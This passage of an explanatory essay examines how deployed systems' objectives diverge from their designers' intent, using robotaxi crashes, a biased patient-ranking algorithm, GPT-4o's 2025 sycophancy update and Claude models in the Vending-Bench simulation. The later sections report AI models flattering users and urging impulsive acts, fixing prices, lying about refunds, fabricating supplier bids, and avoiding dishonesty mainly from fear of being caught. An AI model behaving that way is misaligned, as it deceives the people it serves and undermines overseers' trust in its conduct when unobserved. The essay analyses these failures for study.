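| Waymo cars, 2026 | An order of priority among freeway hazards | Avoid hazards and stay out of closed lanes |
| Ranking of patients, studied in 2019 | Predict each patient's medical costs | Find the patients who most need extra care |
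| GPT-4o, 2025 | A weighted mix of rewards, including users' ratings | Useful and honest answers |
| Claude Opus 4.7, 2026 | Training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents | A capable and honest business agent |

### A car that pulled over after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

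Cruise had designed its cars to either stay put or pull out of traffic after a collision, depending on the type of collision. Pulling over is often safer, because a car stopped in a lane can cause another crash. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, traced the car's wrong choice to three errors. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the car failed to detect the woman's location, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own position.

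The main fault was therefore in perception. If the car had recognized that the collision was frontal and that the person was now underneath it, the same design would have called for an emergency stop. But the design was also partly at fault, because it let the car drive on after hitting someone it could no longer locate. Google DeepMind's term "mistake", for harm that a system did not know it would cause, fits what the car did but describes the designers' decision less well, since they chose how the car should act when it had lost track of a pedestrian. The investigation also concluded that a human driver would have done better.

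Cruise was unlikely to learn about this case from its own driving. When it recalled its 950 cars that November, it estimated that a crash with a similar risk of serious injury would have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver by then, so the chance that they had met at least one such crash was between 5% and 39%. By the 3/n rule, Cruise would have needed 30 million miles without such a crash to rule out the higher rate. Engineers who thought of the situation could have staged it with a dummy in an afternoon.

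### Closed freeway lanes

Road works are much more common than a person trapped under a car, and Waymo's designers had certainly thought of them. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in July 2026 with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes two groups of incidents. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs that closed a ramp and entered freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where work was under way.

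Waymo attributed the Phoenix incidents to a perception fault, saying the cars did not recognize the signs. For the Bay Area, it wrote that the cars had wrongly put avoiding other hazards first "and/or" had not recognized the construction zone. Better perception would not have helped a car that recognized the closure but entered anyway because it gave more weight to avoiding something else. That car had the wrong priorities, while a car that mistook the closed lane for an open one may have had the right ones. Waymo's wording does not establish how many of the seven cars had each fault. Waymo also doesn't explain whether engineers wrote the priorities or the software learned them, so outsiders can't tell whether a wrong priority came from a misspecified objective or from bad generalization.

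The remedy doesn't distinguish between these explanations either, because it addressed all of them at once. Waymo updated the software to recognize construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car detects that it may be in one. It also made operational changes to identify planned closures in advance, which could help even a car that can't read the signs. By 29 June, every car capable of driverless operation had the new software.

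The failures resumed in the autumn, when Waymo's cars entered closed lanes at least eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Waymo then issued another update, but within days three more cars drove into coned-off freeway lanes. Some of the autumn incidents involved a newer generation of the system, which the July recall had not covered, but others involved the generation that had received the remedy. Wilkins quotes the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which again covers both perception and decision-making. Waymo had distinguishing cases to work from after the spring incidents, but correcting the system's behaviour in those cases was evidently not enough to correct it for closed lanes in general.

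On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo paused freeway rides in its other markets as well. A widely shared video had also shown a Waymo car trying to get past police who were holding back traffic (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

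Waymo later recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over two faults. One was the problem with closed lanes. The other, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), was that cars failed to stay stopped when police directed them by hand. Both cases resemble the door with the broken latch. An empty lane is usually open, and a clear junction with a green light is usually safe to enter, but a row of cones or an officer's raised hand changes what the driver should do.

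### Medical costs instead of medical need

In other systems, the specified objective differs from the intended one all the time. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined commercial software that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year. Sicker people usually cost more, so its users treated a high predicted cost as a sign of high need.

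Cost also depends on how much care people receive. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, largely because they had less access to care. The software predicted costs accurately for both groups, so it ranked Black patients as less needy than they were. At the score where a patient automatically qualified for consideration, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Removing this gap would have raised the Black share of qualifying patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

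The specified objective was wrong throughout the training data, though the software's perception and capability were fine. Training on another million patients would only have made the software better at predicting the wrong thing. Testing it on new patients would not have exposed the problem if the testers compared its predictions with actual costs. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores with a separate measure of health. When they worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, the bias fell by 84%.

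The evidence is also much better than for the cars. Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, costs and medical records of nearly 50,000 patients, including those the software ranked correctly, so they could calculate how far the ranking was off and for whom. They could do this because the error was common. The same data would probably have contained no example of an error that affects one patient in a million.

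### User ratings as a reward

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 also went wrong in everyday conversation. OpenAI finished releasing it to ChatGPT users on 25 April and started withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company did not want this behaviour, which its Model Spec explicitly discourages. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described a default personality meant to be useful, supportive and respectful of different values.

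The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Suppose, for illustration, that the main reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. The main reward alone favors the candid answer, but if the two rewards are added with equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.5 to 1.3.

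| Weight on users' ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Two changes that each moved 20% of the reward weight towards what users like would look harmless separately, but together they would make flattery score higher than other answers. Training would then push the model towards flattery.

This points to a fault in the objective. The model probably did not lack the capability to behave better, because OpenAI reduced much of the harm within hours by changing the system prompt, before it restored the old model. However, OpenAI describes its account as an early assessment. It has not published the weights of the reward signals or a comparison of models trained with and without each change, so how much the ratings contributed to the problem is uncertain.

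Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. But the trial measured success partly by thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences, which have the same weakness as the new reward. It could not detect excessive flattery, just as a comparison with actual costs could not detect unmet medical need. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway because users' reactions were positive. The tests OpenAI required before release did not include one for flattery.

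OpenAI observed that people were also asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more often than a year earlier. Agreeing too readily with someone about the wording of an email does little damage, but it is dangerous when they are thinking of stopping their medication. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, even a reaction that occurs in one user in 100,000 would affect 5,000 people.

### Business training and dishonesty

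Claude Opus 4.7 is a released model, but the behaviour described here took place in a simulation. In Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and tries to make as much money as possible. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 and two other Claude models formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

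Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.8, reports that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in standing up to hostile agents had contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour. Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. Ye and colleagues describe the side effect as found after deployment, but Anthropic's account doesn't give a date or mention any harm to customers.

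Opus 4.8 was more honest but much worse at business. Andon Labs found no lies about refunds, but the model still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. It sent roughly 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and it accepted prices about twice as high. The training had apparently taught the model both to recognize fraud and to act dishonestly itself.

We can't tell from this whether the reward was wrong or the model generalized badly from a correct one. If training rewarded profitable deals however the model achieved them, it also rewarded lies that secured those deals, and the objective was misspecified. If training rewarded only honest bargaining, the model generalized badly from toughness to deceit. To tell which happened, we would need the training tasks and scoring rules, which Anthropic has not published.

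The business training does not fully explain these results. The two Opus models differed in other ways, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment, and Andon Labs had seen similar misconduct in the earlier Opus 4.6. Some of the loss in performance probably had another cause, because Opus 4.8 did considerably better when Andon Labs had it reason less before acting. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a later model, Claude Opus 5, set a record for profit in the simulation while fabricating bids from suppliers.

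Andon Labs also noticed that when Opus 4.8 turned down a dishonest scheme, it usually reasoned about being caught, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reasoned about ethics. The objectives "be honest" and "avoid punishment" lead to the same behaviour wherever dishonesty could be punished, so the cleaner record in the simulation is weak evidence about what Opus 4.8 would do where it saw no risk of being caught. The model also often recognized that it was in a simulation, which makes it harder to infer from the results how well or badly it would behave in a real business.

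### How incidents become known

These cases show that a system's objective can differ from what its developers intended in deployment, not only in toy mazes. They are a poor basis for estimating how often this happens or which kind of fault is most common, because only incidents that someone notices get counted. ChatGPT's flattery was obvious to millions of people within a weekend, but a model that gave slightly too much encouragement to people with one rare illness might never attract attention.

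What the public learns also depends on the company. Cruise acknowledges that California authorities suspended its permits partly because, in their view, it had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise then hired a law firm and Exponent to investigate, and its regulatory filing shows that a judge had directed it to submit the law firm's report. The published findings are probably the fullest public account of any of these failures except the patient ranking. But as Koopman (2024) notes, the lawyers concentrated on who knew what and who told whom, and the published version of the 86-page technical analysis is redacted. Crashes that don't lead to a legal dispute seldom get as much scrutiny.

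Most incident reports also omit how often the system faced the same situation, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. Waymo's July filing describes 13 cars that entered construction zones, but not how many closures its cars had met and handled correctly. If they had met 100, the failure rate would be 13%, and if they had met 100,000, it would be 0.013%. The 13 entries are also not independent. Five of the Phoenix entries happened on one day and all seven in the Bay Area on another, so the total is closer to three tests of the software than 13. Waymo gave the share of recalled vehicles with the defect as 100%, as we would expect when every car runs the same program. A whole fleet can therefore misread the same row of cones, even if only some human drivers might.

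### A good average and a bad exception

The same company has some of the best safety figures in the industry. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, *Fortune*, November 2026). The analysis is Waymo's own and depends on how it chose the human drivers for comparison, but that choice alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

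The construction-zone failures don't contradict the 82% reduction in injury crashes. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had 180. If closed lanes had caused 10 more crashes that no human would have had, the total would be 190 and the reduction 81%. But Waymo said the incidents behind California's order caused no collisions or injuries, and a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone doesn't add to the count of injury crashes, even if it nearly hits a worker.

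The average should carry a great deal of weight in deciding whether to allow the cars on city streets. The cars appear to be well worth having by Marklund and colleagues' standard, which compares a system with what would have happened without it. But deciding whether to allow them on a freeway with night-time road works requires the failure rate for closed lanes, which can't be calculated from the average.

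Even 270 million miles of driving may be too few to reveal the rarest failures. If Waymo's cars had covered that distance without dragging a pedestrian, the 3/n rule would rule out only rates above about one in 90 million miles. Cruise estimated that its own fault would occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so a fault at the rare end of that range could still have gone undetected.
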